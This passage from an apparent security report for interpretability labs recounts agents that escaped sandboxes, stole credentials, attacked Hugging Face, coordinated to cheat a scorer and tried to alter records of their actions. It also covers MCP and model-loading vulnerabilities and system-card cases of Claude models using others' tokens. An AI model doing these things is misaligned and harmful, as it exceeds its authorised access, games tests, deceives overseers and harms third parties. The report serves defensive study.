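The agents used valid credentials at almost every stage. They began with one that OpenAI had given them to install packages, then used others that people had exposed online, and finally stole credentials from inside Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first public disclosure that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. They used one as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two. A stronger sandbox could have stopped the agents from reaching the services that accepted the exposed credentials,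 but those credentials would still have been valid.

### Detection and first containment

Hugging Face detected the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it uses language models to sort security alerts, and that several related signals led it to the compromise. It then had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack code and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own servers. It says using the model reduced the work from days to hours.

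The company rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

By then, agents had also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. This attack was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, but it finally alerted OpenAI. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's permissions. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets in a cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Just over an hour later, they used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from an Artifactory container to its host machine. They then gained administrator access to the cluster.

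Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Much of the most serious access to OpenAI's systems happened in that interval. Agents running on a second unreleased model found signing-key material that other agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage during the earlier attacks, and used it to regain administrator rights.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same attack, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

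Among its first containment measures, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that they had used for messages. The company blocked ExploitGym from running, required all workloads in this environment to run in micro virtual machines, and at first denied those workloads any outbound network access. It later removed Artifactory from the environment.

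By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all workloads that used the main model's family and had locked down the weights. It stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. Four days later, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's Artifactory release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI, so other organisations running Artifactory also needed to update it.

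| Layer | What it assumed | What happened | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel and settings leave no way out | Agents broke out into the surrounding machine | Patch kernels quickly and don't rely on a container alone |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and its connections are secure | Agents took control inside the virtual machine, but OpenAI describes no escape to the physical machine | Give each untrusted run its own virtual machine |
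| Network rules | Permitted services won't pass requests on | The rules blocked a direct connection, but agents went through Artifactory | Restrict what permitted services can reach |
| Package mirror | Agents will use it only to get packages | Agents used it to relay requests and exchange messages | Disconnect it from the internet and give each run its own read-only access |

### Why the agents kept going

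Tasks without a known solution were a major cause. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (about 22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. One possible reason this is higher than 22% is that OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent obtained it, so a model could have "solved" some impossible tasks by cheating.

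OpenAI had also trained the main model to persist, and it let some agents reason for much longer than its commercial products allow. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. Researchers usually want an agent to keep trying, but once it has tried every permitted approach to an impossible task, only forbidden ones are left, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for finding forbidden approaches.

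The agents didn't need to attack Hugging Face, even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags from public information. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to pass the expected check by deception, including by trying to alter records of their own actions.

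Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's first disclosure in July emphasised the search for test solutions, but METR found that learning about the scorer seemed more important. METR used an AI model to classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR had little time to check these classifications, so the exact split is uncertain. Many agents seem to have had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

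The message board let agents do things they had little reason to do alone. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. Once the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined in. A shared service with write access can turn many copies of an agent into a group, even though the researchers running them may think of them as separate experiments.

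The agents also had no obvious way to give up or ask for help. METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found three to six, none of which alerted anyone. One reasoned that there was no user to notify. OpenAI could have let agents report that a task seemed impossible and rewarded them when they were right. This would have taken little effort to provide, though agents trained so heavily to persist might still have ignored the option.

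OpenAI was slow to connect what its different teams had seen. One team saw the message board in May, on-call responders found it in June, and the leaders who handled the July outage still didn't understand the board's importance. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But an accurate alert in June had not stopped the run.

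### Did the agents go rogue?

Whether "rogue" is the right word depends partly on what the agents understood. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while exploring what it could do. Fortune suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) treats the attack as an accident.

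METR's findings, published about four weeks after the Fortune article, strongly suggest that the agents knew they weren't supposed to attack Hugging Face. One wrote that its user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for signs of this awareness and found no agent that had concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

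A few agents held back. One refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, which it considered social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). The agent that had proposed the email accepted the veto. Such hesitation rarely changed what the agents did, but it shows that they could recognise some boundaries and sometimes respected them.

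The attack can fairly be called "accidental" on OpenAI's part, since nobody there intended it, but the word is less accurate for the agents, many of which knew they were going beyond their task. The agents were "rogue" in the sense that they acted without permission and outside human control. The term is misleading if it implies that they wanted to harm Hugging Face or had planned a rebellion, because their written reasoning was mostly about passing a test and helping other agents pass it.

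According to OpenAI's account, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering credentials and access that might be useful to the group. The group had formed to cheat on a test, so gathering access was still some way from an independent goal. But people worry about a rogue AI doing this sort of thing, and it can do the same damage whatever the motive.

### What the outside investigators could examine

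Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. After they raised the problem, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much fuller set. In the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. METR estimates that the final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

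OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators couldn't examine the May warnings or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or collect data directly from OpenAI's systems.

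OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report and allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free model use worth roughly $400,000. It also acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

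Because there was so much material, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing some misconduct too charitably. They noticed no deliberate deception, but weren't confident that they would have noticed it.

METR's report is therefore strong evidence about how the agents reasoned and worked together, but much weaker evidence about why OpenAI's security failed. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI's own explanation of that failure. The company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings.

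### What carries over to interpretability research

METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. It refers to a report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI also disclosed in its July update that its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts during other evaluations, but said it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

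An interpretability laboratory shouldn't use these events to estimate how often its own agents will attack something, because ExploitGym asked agents to hack, gave some of them very large budgets and ran them without the usual safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they used the harness and standing instructions from its products. These results are preliminary, and a hundredth of 700 attacking agents would still be seven. But the results suggest that ordinary instructions and checks make a large difference, so a laboratory should have a good reason for removing them.

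The May warnings are more relevant to ordinary research because the agents involved were trying to complete a spreadsheet and find a protein file. Interpretability agents often meet similar obstacles, such as a missing package, a dataset they can't download or a tool that doesn't work. Goodfire's agents, for example, got around a block on installing packages. A laboratory can avoid many of these problems by preparing the software and data before a run. If something is still missing, the agent should be able to stop and ask a person for it.

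A research question can also be impossible to answer without anyone realising. An agent may spend days looking for a feature that represents a concept when the model has no such feature. If the scoring system gives credit only for finding one, it encourages the agent to submit something false or look for the answer elsewhere. Accepting a well-supported "not found" as a result would reduce that pressure and produce better research.

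Some projects need agents to share information, as Chen and colleagues' agents did through their forum. The July incident doesn't rule out all such forums, but a laboratory should know which agents can communicate and keep a record of what they share. Agents can also communicate without a messaging tool by leaving files where other agents will look, so the laboratory needs to check less obvious places that several agents can write to, such as package caches, results stores and checkpoint folders.

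The published reports give less guidance about protecting weights. OpenAI says it moved the main model's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed copies from their original locations. It has not reported that agents copied, changed or searched for the weights of any model. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the administrator access and secrets agents had obtained by 19 July would have let them reach stored checkpoints.

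An agent whose code runs beside the model might be able to read the weights without breaking through any layer of its sandbox. It would then need only a way to send them out. A laboratory that studies a private model this way should therefore check every service the machine can contact, including the one that supplies its software packages.

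## Flaws in tool servers and in software that loads models and data

The package server in the July incident was ordinary software with flaws that OpenAI didn't know about. A research machine runs similar software. Its tool server accepts requests and starts programs, and its libraries open model and data files that strangers may have made. A flaw in any of this software can let someone run code on the machine that holds the weights, even if the agent does nothing wrong.

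### Why a tool server is a target

MCP connects a client, usually the agent's harness, to a tool server in one of two ways. The stdio transport is for local servers. The client starts the server by running a command from a configuration file, then exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output. The other transport sends messages over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. It suits servers on other machines, but people also use it for local servers.

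A local server often runs with the same permissions as the client that started it. On a researcher's workstation, these may give it access to private checkpoints, keys to a computing cluster and the results folder. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs a malicious server has already allowed it to execute code.

Model Context Protocol's (MCP's) *Security Best Practices* (2025) describes three main ways to attack a local server. An attacker can change the command that starts it, hide malicious code in the server itself, or reach a poorly protected server left running. The last attack can come from a website through DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a program on the user's machine as part of the attacker's site. According to GitLab's vulnerability database, the official Python kit for building MCP servers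 did not block this by default until version 1.23.0. The flaw affected HTTP servers without authentication, but not stdio servers.

A notebook server runs commands as its normal function, so an attacker who can send it requests may not need another flaw to run their own commands. On an ordinary server, the attacker would still have to find a way to do that.

### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Security researchers give each publicly disclosed flaw a CVE number and usually a severity score out of 10. Several versions of the scoring system, CVSS, are in use, and they can give the same flaw very different scores.

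OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, describes a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that lets clients built for local servers connect to remote ones. A malicious server could send a crafted web address during login that made the user's machine run commands. JFrog, which reported the flaw, demonstrated full control over the commands on Windows. A laboratory that connects to an outside server just to search the literature might not expect that server to be able to run commands on the laboratory's machine.

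MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers, has a web page and a proxy that starts the server under test. *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that the proxy didn't check who was sending it requests, so an outsider could use it to start programs. Developers tend to run such tools on their own workstations, where they also keep their credentials.

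A flaw from July 2026 in jupyter-mcp-server is closer to interpretability work. Like Goodfire's Scribe, this program lets an agent read, edit and run cells in a Jupyter notebook. Pluto Security, a company that sells protection for AI tools, found that the server's main entry point required a token but two routes added later did not. An attacker could use those routes to switch the agent to a different notebook. The routes also lacked the check against DNS rebinding, so a malicious website could make the switch if the researcher visited it.

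In Pluto's demonstrations, the agent saved confidential data to the attacker's notebook in one case and copied a false revenue figure into the real notebook in another. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't notice either switch, and a more capable model probably wouldn't have, because the server gave no sign that anything had changed. In an interpretability experiment, the same flaw could leak activations or plant a false measurement that the agent would unknowingly report. The developers fixed both flaws within five days by checking every request before it reached any route, which is the complete mediation that Goodfire's notebook set-up lacked.

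Another program, mcp-run-python, was meant to let agents run Python in isolation. *CVE-2026-25905* (2026), from Croatia's computer emergency team CERT.hr, explains that the Python code could alter the surrounding JavaScript environment and take over the server. The project's owners have archived it, so a fix is unlikely. GCVE's *GHSA-pfv4-wmph-5gc6* (2026) recommends changing the source code to remove the connection between the Python and JavaScript environments, or running the code in a separate container. The flaw's medium severity score may understate the danger to a research laboratory, because an attacker needs a way to get Python code onto the server and a research agent supplies such code as part of its job.

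Opening a notebook file can also run malicious code. GajShield, a security company, describes a flaw in marimo, a Python notebook program, that let a notebook's settings specify an MCP command. Opening the notebook for editing could start that command before the user ran any cells. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44727* (2026) records a flaw in Jupyter Server, the software behind Jupyter's web pages, that let a displayed notebook take over the user's session and run code. Researchers often share notebooks, and often open them just to look at the figures.

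| Software | Class of flaw | Severity score | Possible effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-remote | Command injection | 9.6 on CVSS 3 (OSV) | A remote server runs commands on the user's machine | Version 0.1.16 (GitLab) |
| MCP Inspector | Missing authentication | 9.4 on CVSS 4 (INCIBE) | An outsider starts programs on the developer's machine | Version 0.14.1 |
| jupyter-mcp-server | Missing authentication and origin checks | 7.3 and 9.3 (Pluto Security) | An attacker redirects the agent to another notebook | Version 1.0.3 |
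| mcp-run-python | Sandbox escape | 5.8 on CVSS 3 (CERT.hr) | Submitted code takes over the tool server | None expected, so use a separate container |
| marimo | Code injection | 8.7 on CVSS 4 (GajShield) | Opening a notebook starts a program | Version 0.23.15 |
| Jupyter Server | Cross-site scripting | 9.3 on CVSS 4, 5.4 on CVSS 3 (INCIBE) | Viewing a notebook leads to code execution | Version 2.20 |

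Some projects don't respond to vulnerability reports. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7810* (2026) describes a flaw in python-notebook-mcp, a small notebook server, that let requests reach files outside the intended folder. Someone had already published a working attack, and the project hadn't replied to the report. A laboratory that depends on a tool like this has to repair it, isolate it or stop using it.

### The dispute over MCP's local transport

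In April 2026, OX Security, which sells software security products, claimed that MCP itself had a critical design flaw. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* focuses on the command that starts a local server. The official MCP development kits run whatever command the configuration contains. If a product lets outsiders influence that configuration, perhaps through a settings page, they can run any program.

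OX reported running commands on six live platforms and listed ten affected products, three of which had patches at the time. One of the unpatched products was GPT Researcher, an agent for online research. In the coding program Windsurf, hostile text could cause commands to run without the user clicking anything. OX also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP directories, and nine accepted it.

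OX asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the official kits to run only approved commands or only servers declared in a manifest. Anthropic declined. By OX's account, it called the behaviour "expected" and said that developers were responsible for checking what they put in the configuration. In its own guidance, the MCP project similarly calls stdio "not inherently vulnerable" and recommends it for local servers because it limits access to the client that started them.

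The two sides largely agree about what the software does. A client has to run a command to start a local program, and a researcher who writes their own configuration gives an attacker no new capability. OX's headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are therefore weak evidence of how many people an attacker could harm. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that supports OX, reports that OX confirmed 7,374 public servers as vulnerable.

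But OX has a good argument that the kits are too easy to misuse. When developers of so many products make the same mistake, a safer default could protect people the documentation hasn't reached. OX's proposed list of approved commands is less sure to work. Two of the products OX broke into, Flowise and Upsonic, already restricted commands. Many legitimate servers start through general-purpose package runners, and a list that permits these runners would still let them download and run almost any package. Allowing only declared servers would be stricter, provided an attacker couldn't alter the declarations.

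A future update seems unlikely to remove the risk soon. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a major new version that changed how clients communicate with remote servers and tightened authorisation, but it announced no change to how clients start local servers. Anthropic also no longer decides alone whether to make such a change, because it donated MCP to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in 2025.

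Laboratories should therefore treat an MCP configuration file as a program. An agent that can edit the file may be able to make the harness start a program outside the agent's sandbox. MCP's security guidance requires clients with one-click installation to show the user the full command and ask for approval. This step helps when a person installs a server but does little during an unattended run, so it is safest to keep the file where the agent can't write to it.

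### How loading a model can run code

Researchers have long saved PyTorch models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can make Python call almost any function. This flexibility lets researchers save a model together with its training state and custom settings, but opening someone else's checkpoint can also run code they put in it, with the permissions of whoever opened it.

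PyTorch added a safer loading mode, `weights_only`, that accepts only a limited set of object types. In April 2025, the project disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that let a malicious file run code even in this mode. Ji'an Zhou found the flaw, which scored 9.3 on CVSS 4. PyTorch had already fixed it in version 2.6.0, released in January 2025, which also made `weights_only` the default.

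This flaw was especially bad because it affected people who had followed the advice to use `weights_only`, many of whom had reasonably assumed that it let them open untrusted checkpoints safely. The mode is still worth using in an up-to-date version, but its safety depends on a filter working perfectly inside a format designed to rebuild arbitrary objects.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported finding two malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. When loaded, their pickle files opened a connection to an outside address and gave whoever controlled it access to the machine. Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous pickle files, but its scanner hadn't flagged these because they were malformed and it couldn't analyse them properly. Loading them still ran the malicious code. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of hearing about them. ReversingLabs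 thought they looked more like a test of the technique than an active campaign, and it didn't identify any victims.

Datasets can carry programs as well. Hugging Face's `datasets` library used to let publishers include a Python script that downloaded and arranged their data, and loading the dataset ran the script. The library later began asking for permission first, and version 4.0 dropped these scripts in July 2025. Projects that use an older version may still run them. Data files without scripts can also be unsafe, because the software that reads images, archives and tables can have flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used malicious datasets to run code on its processing machines.

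Interpretability researchers load many files besides the model, including sparse autoencoders, steering directions and saved activations. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, has its own file format, which can also contain pickles, although NumPy has not loaded them by default since 2019. A laboratory that checks its models carefully may overlook that loading a colleague's autoencoder could also run code.

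### What safetensors changes

Hugging Face developed safetensors to store a model's numbers without any instructions for rebuilding objects. A safetensors file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header, which is plain structured text listing the name, number type, dimensions and position of each array. The rest of the file is the numbers. A loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, so it doesn't need to run anything from the file.

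This simplicity makes the file easy to check. If an array has dimensions d₁ to dₖ and each number takes b bytes, its start and end positions must satisfy:

end − start = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ × b

For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with two bytes per number must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader can reject a file whose header doesn't match its contents. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the format and its software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file execute code. A loader could still have an undiscovered bug, but its task is much simpler than interpreting pickles.

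Safetensors only protects the loading of a model's weights. Some models also come with their own Python code because Hugging Face's Transformers library doesn't support their design. The library requires permission to run this code, and its error message includes instructions for granting it. An agent trying to get past the error may follow them. Researchers can avoid this by reviewing the code in advance and keeping an approved copy, so that the agent has no reason to download it.

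The format also includes no check that the weights are the right ones. Someone could replace a model with a version trained to behave badly, and the replacement would load without errors.

Converting an old checkpoint to safetensors is itself risky because the converter usually has to open the pickle first. In 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could have used a malicious model to take over Hugging Face's conversion service. The attacker could then have proposed changes to other people's models under the service's name. Users would have received safetensors files as expected, but the attacker could have altered the weights inside.

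### Which flaws matter most beside the weights

A published severity score usually doesn't consider what else is on the machine, so a laboratory has to assess that itself. The highest priority is any flaw that lets someone without a valid credential run code as an account that can read the weights. MCP Inspector's missing authentication would qualify if a researcher ran the tool under such an account. The jupyter-mcp-server flaw could be nearly as serious. Its first effect is only to change which notebook the agent uses, but that would let an attacker feed instructions or false data into a trusted session.

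Flaws in loading software deserve similar attention because a program that loads a model often runs in the same process that holds the weights. Malicious code in the file can then reach the weights without having to escape a sandbox. This matters most when a laboratory compares a private model with one it has downloaded, or applies someone else's autoencoder to a private model's activations.

The severity of a sandbox escape such as the one in mcp-run-python depends on where the server runs and what it can access. An attacker gains little by taking over a server in a disposable container with no weights or credentials. But if the researcher started the server under their own account on the model's machine, the attacker may gain the same access as that account, including to any weights and credentials it can read.

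### Pinned versions, signed files and separate loading machines

Some tool configurations fetch the latest version of a server each time they start it. If an attacker takes over the package, the laboratory automatically installs the malicious version at the next start. The laboratory can prevent this by pinning each package to an exact version and hash. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. Researchers can also pin models and datasets to a particular revision.

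Pinning also preserves old flaws. A laboratory that pinned mcp-remote to version 0.1.15 and never updated it would remain vulnerable even after a fixed version was released. Someone has to watch for security advisories and update the pins, preferably on a test machine first. This takes regular work, but it lets the laboratory examine each change before the updated software has access to the weights.

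A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not who made the file. An attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash defeats the check. A digital signature solves this problem as long as the signing key is safe. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model signing project in April 2025. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the model, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The user's software checks the signature against the publisher's expected identity, then recomputes the hashes, and the check fails if any of them differ from the list.

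The user has to verify the signature before opening the model, because a malicious pickle could run first and interfere with the check. A valid signature only proves where a model came from, and a publisher can sign a harmful one. Signing is most useful inside a laboratory, where a team can sign each approved checkpoint and set the model process to load only those. An agent that can edit a copy of the weights then can't pass the copy off as the original unless the agent can access the signing key.

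A separate loading machine offers stronger protection for files that a laboratory can't trust in advance. The machine has no credentials, private weights or network connection. It opens the downloaded checkpoint, writes the numbers to a safetensors file and passes on only that file. Any malicious code in the checkpoint runs where there is little to steal. The laboratory erases the machine before loading anything else, so one malicious checkpoint can't affect the next conversion.

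Converting an untrusted checkpoint to safetensors on a separate machine is inconvenient for quick experiments, because large checkpoints take time to copy and some need custom code to load. Malicious code in the checkpoint could also change the weights during conversion. If the original publisher offers a signed safetensors version, downloading that is easier and safer. Otherwise, the laboratory can test the converted model on public data first, and load it on a machine that holds private weights only if an experiment needs the two together.

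## Keys and tokens within the agent's reach

Patches and signatures protect a research machine from flawed software and altered files, but they don't stop anyone with a valid key. An experiment usually needs several keys, and researchers tend to leave them where an agent's code can read them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got much of their access from a credential shared by many workloads and from others that people had exposed publicly.

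### Where an experiment keeps its credentials

A typical experiment downloads a model, fetches checkpoints from storage, runs jobs on a cluster, saves code and records measurements. Each service requires a credential, and most login tools save it so that the researcher doesn't have to enter it again.

| Credential | Where it tends to sit | What it may open beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub token | An environment variable or a file in the researcher's home folder | The owner's other private models and datasets |
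| Cloud storage key | A settings file, or a service that issues temporary keys to the machine | Every checkpoint and results file the account can reach |
| Compute cluster key | A key file or cluster settings in the home folder | Colleagues' jobs, and secrets stored on the cluster |
| Code repository token | The Git program's saved logins | Code that other people will run |
| Experiment tracker key | An environment variable or a file in the home folder | The measurements of every project in the team's account |

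Researchers often create one credential for all their work, so it gives access to far more than the current experiment needs. Some sessions don't need a credential at all. For example, Hugging Face requires users to log in and accept a licence before they can download Gemma 2, but a researcher can download the model before the run and leave the token out of the session.

What a program may read generally depends on the account it runs under, not who wrote it. A program the agent wrote can therefore open the researcher's saved logins if it runs under the researcher's account. Environment variables, which are short settings a program receives from whatever started it, spread just as easily. A notebook kernel started from the researcher's terminal gets a copy of all the terminal's environment variables and normally passes them on to every program it starts.

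Code within a single Python process is even less separated, because any of it can inspect what other code has created, including a storage library's logged-in connection. Reading another process's memory is harder, but many systems allow it when both processes run under the same account.

Leaving a key out of the agent's instructions doesn't keep it from the agent. A key can also leak without any misuse. An agent that prints its settings to find out why a download failed will copy the key into its transcript, which the laboratory may keep for years or share with collaborators.

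Many cloud machines can also get temporary credentials from an internal address, where the service often responds to requests from any program on the machine. According to the Model Context Protocol's guidance, a malicious tool server can trick a client into contacting such addresses during login and may learn the response. The guidance recommends blocking internal addresses and routing the client's requests through a proxy that enforces the block. A laboratory should apply the same block to the agent's own code.

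### A tool server as a confused deputy

A laboratory can move the keys out of the session and into a tool server, which then has broader rights than the agent it acts for. If the server uses those rights to do something the agent had no right to request, it is a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder. A user told the compiler to write some of its output to a file in that folder that happened to hold the billing records. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

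Suppose a laboratory stores 40 checkpoints of a private model, and an agent has to find out how checkpoint 12 represents flattery. The tool server offers a function that takes a checkpoint number, a layer and a text, and returns activations. The agent has no storage key, but the server has one that opens all 40 checkpoints, because its developer expected many experiments to use it.

The agent finds a promising feature in checkpoint 12 and requests the same measurement on checkpoint 13 to test whether the feature is stable. The request is scientifically reasonable, but checkpoint 13 belongs to a restricted project. The storage service verifies the tool server's key and sends the file, and the server returns the activations. Nobody has stolen a key or exploited a software flaw, and the storage log shows only that the tool server read a checkpoint, which it does routinely.

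If A is the set of checkpoints this agent may use and S is the set the server's key can open, the agent should be able to reach only those in both sets:

A ∩ S

In the example, A contains one checkpoint and S contains 40, but the agent can reach all 40 because the server never checks A.

The developer could remove the checkpoint number from the function and set it when the run starts. The server could also check each request against a list of what that run may use. Both fixes work as long as the server's code has no flaws. A storage key that opens only checkpoint 12 gives stronger protection, because even someone who takes over the server can't use it to read the other 39. But it requires a separate server, or at least a separate key, for each experiment.

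MCP's guidance uses the term for a narrower case, in which a server connects many clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. A user approves the connection once, and an attacker then registers their own client and exploits the earlier approval. The fix is to ask for the user's consent separately for each client.

### What MCP requires and why it forbids passing tokens on

The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 makes authorization optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out rules for servers that use HTTP, while local stdio servers should take their credentials from the environment. This may leave the server's keys where other code running under the same account can read them.

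The HTTP rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for someone without having their password. The client's first request fails, and the tool server's reply identifies the authorization server to contact and often the permissions, or scopes, that the request needs. Once the user approves, the authorization server issues an access token, which the client sends with every later request. The client must state which tool server the token is for, and a tool server must reject tokens issued for any other server. Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). The July changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026) also include a rule that clients must not reuse their own credentials from one authorization server with another.

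A client should request only the scopes it needs. If it later attempts something that requires another scope, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the client can request a new token. That request should include the scopes the client already had, to avoid losing them. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, presents this as support for long tasks that need extra privileges partway through. As a result, an agent's token tends to become more powerful during a run. A laboratory can limit this by splitting a long experiment into stages and starting each with a new, narrow token.

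Scopes are often too coarse for research. A scope for reading checkpoints doesn't specify which ones, so a server that checked only the scope would make the same mistake as the server in the example. MCP's guidance lists this among common errors. It also warns about handles, the identifiers a server issues so that a client can return to earlier work. A handle might refer to a loaded model that one agent has edited. If the server accepts the handle from anyone who has it, a second agent that finds it can use or change that model.

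Suppose the tool server has to fetch a file from cloud storage for the agent. Under MCP, the server must use a separate token from the storage service's authorization server. Forwarding the token that the client sent, which MCP calls token passthrough, would be the easiest design, but MCP forbids it.

Token passthrough, in which a tool server forwards a client's token to a storage service, is risky because someone who breaks into one service can use the token at any other that accepts it. A client whose token works at the storage service can also bypass the tool server and any limits it places on requests. Passthrough makes the logs less reliable too, because the storage service may record the wrong identity and the tool server may be unable to tell its clients apart. If a laboratory runs many agents behind one server, investigators might then be unable to determine which agent read a checkpoint.

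In *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (2025) complained that the June 2025 version of MCP forbade passthrough without providing a standard way to log in to the second service, and that even official servers couldn't follow the advice. The July 2026 version specifies where the second token must come from. But a developer in a hurry can still give the server one permanent key and use it for every client. This complies with the ban on passthrough but creates a confused deputy.

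WorkOS (2026), which sells login software and so has a commercial interest, says that many developers still don't check that a token was meant for their server, although the rule requiring this check is more than a year old. A laboratory should test any server it installs by sending it a token issued for a different service and confirming that the server rejects the token.

### Cases of agents using credentials nobody gave them

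Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe several agents that found a credential and used it without asking. Two cases occurred while staff were using Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. In one, a user asked the model to open a pull request (a proposal to change shared code) on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token that it recognized as someone else's, and used it.

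In the second case, the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack token on the machine where it was running and used it to post a question under its user's name to a Slack bot in a public channel. This case is less clear-cut than the first because the user had deliberately given the model broad permissions, though few people would expect such permissions to include posting messages as them.

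Anthropic had another model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work to find out how common such behaviour was. The check found "occasional" incidents, including aggressive attempts to acquire tokens, but Anthropic gives no rate. Extra instructions reduced some of the model's excess initiative in coding but didn't help when it operated a computer through the screen.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, from April 2026, describes more determined attempts by earlier versions of that model, which searched for credentials in low-level data about running programs. In several cases they inspected other programs' memory and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, for messaging, source control and its own model service. An agent may therefore find a key even if nobody has saved it in a file.

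The card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a case from an automated audit. The model had to open a pull request, but the GitHub tool was blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's token among the cluster's stored secrets, described using it as "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and opened the pull request anyway. The case shows that the model can recognise a problem and continue, but it is little evidence of how often this happens, because the audit was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

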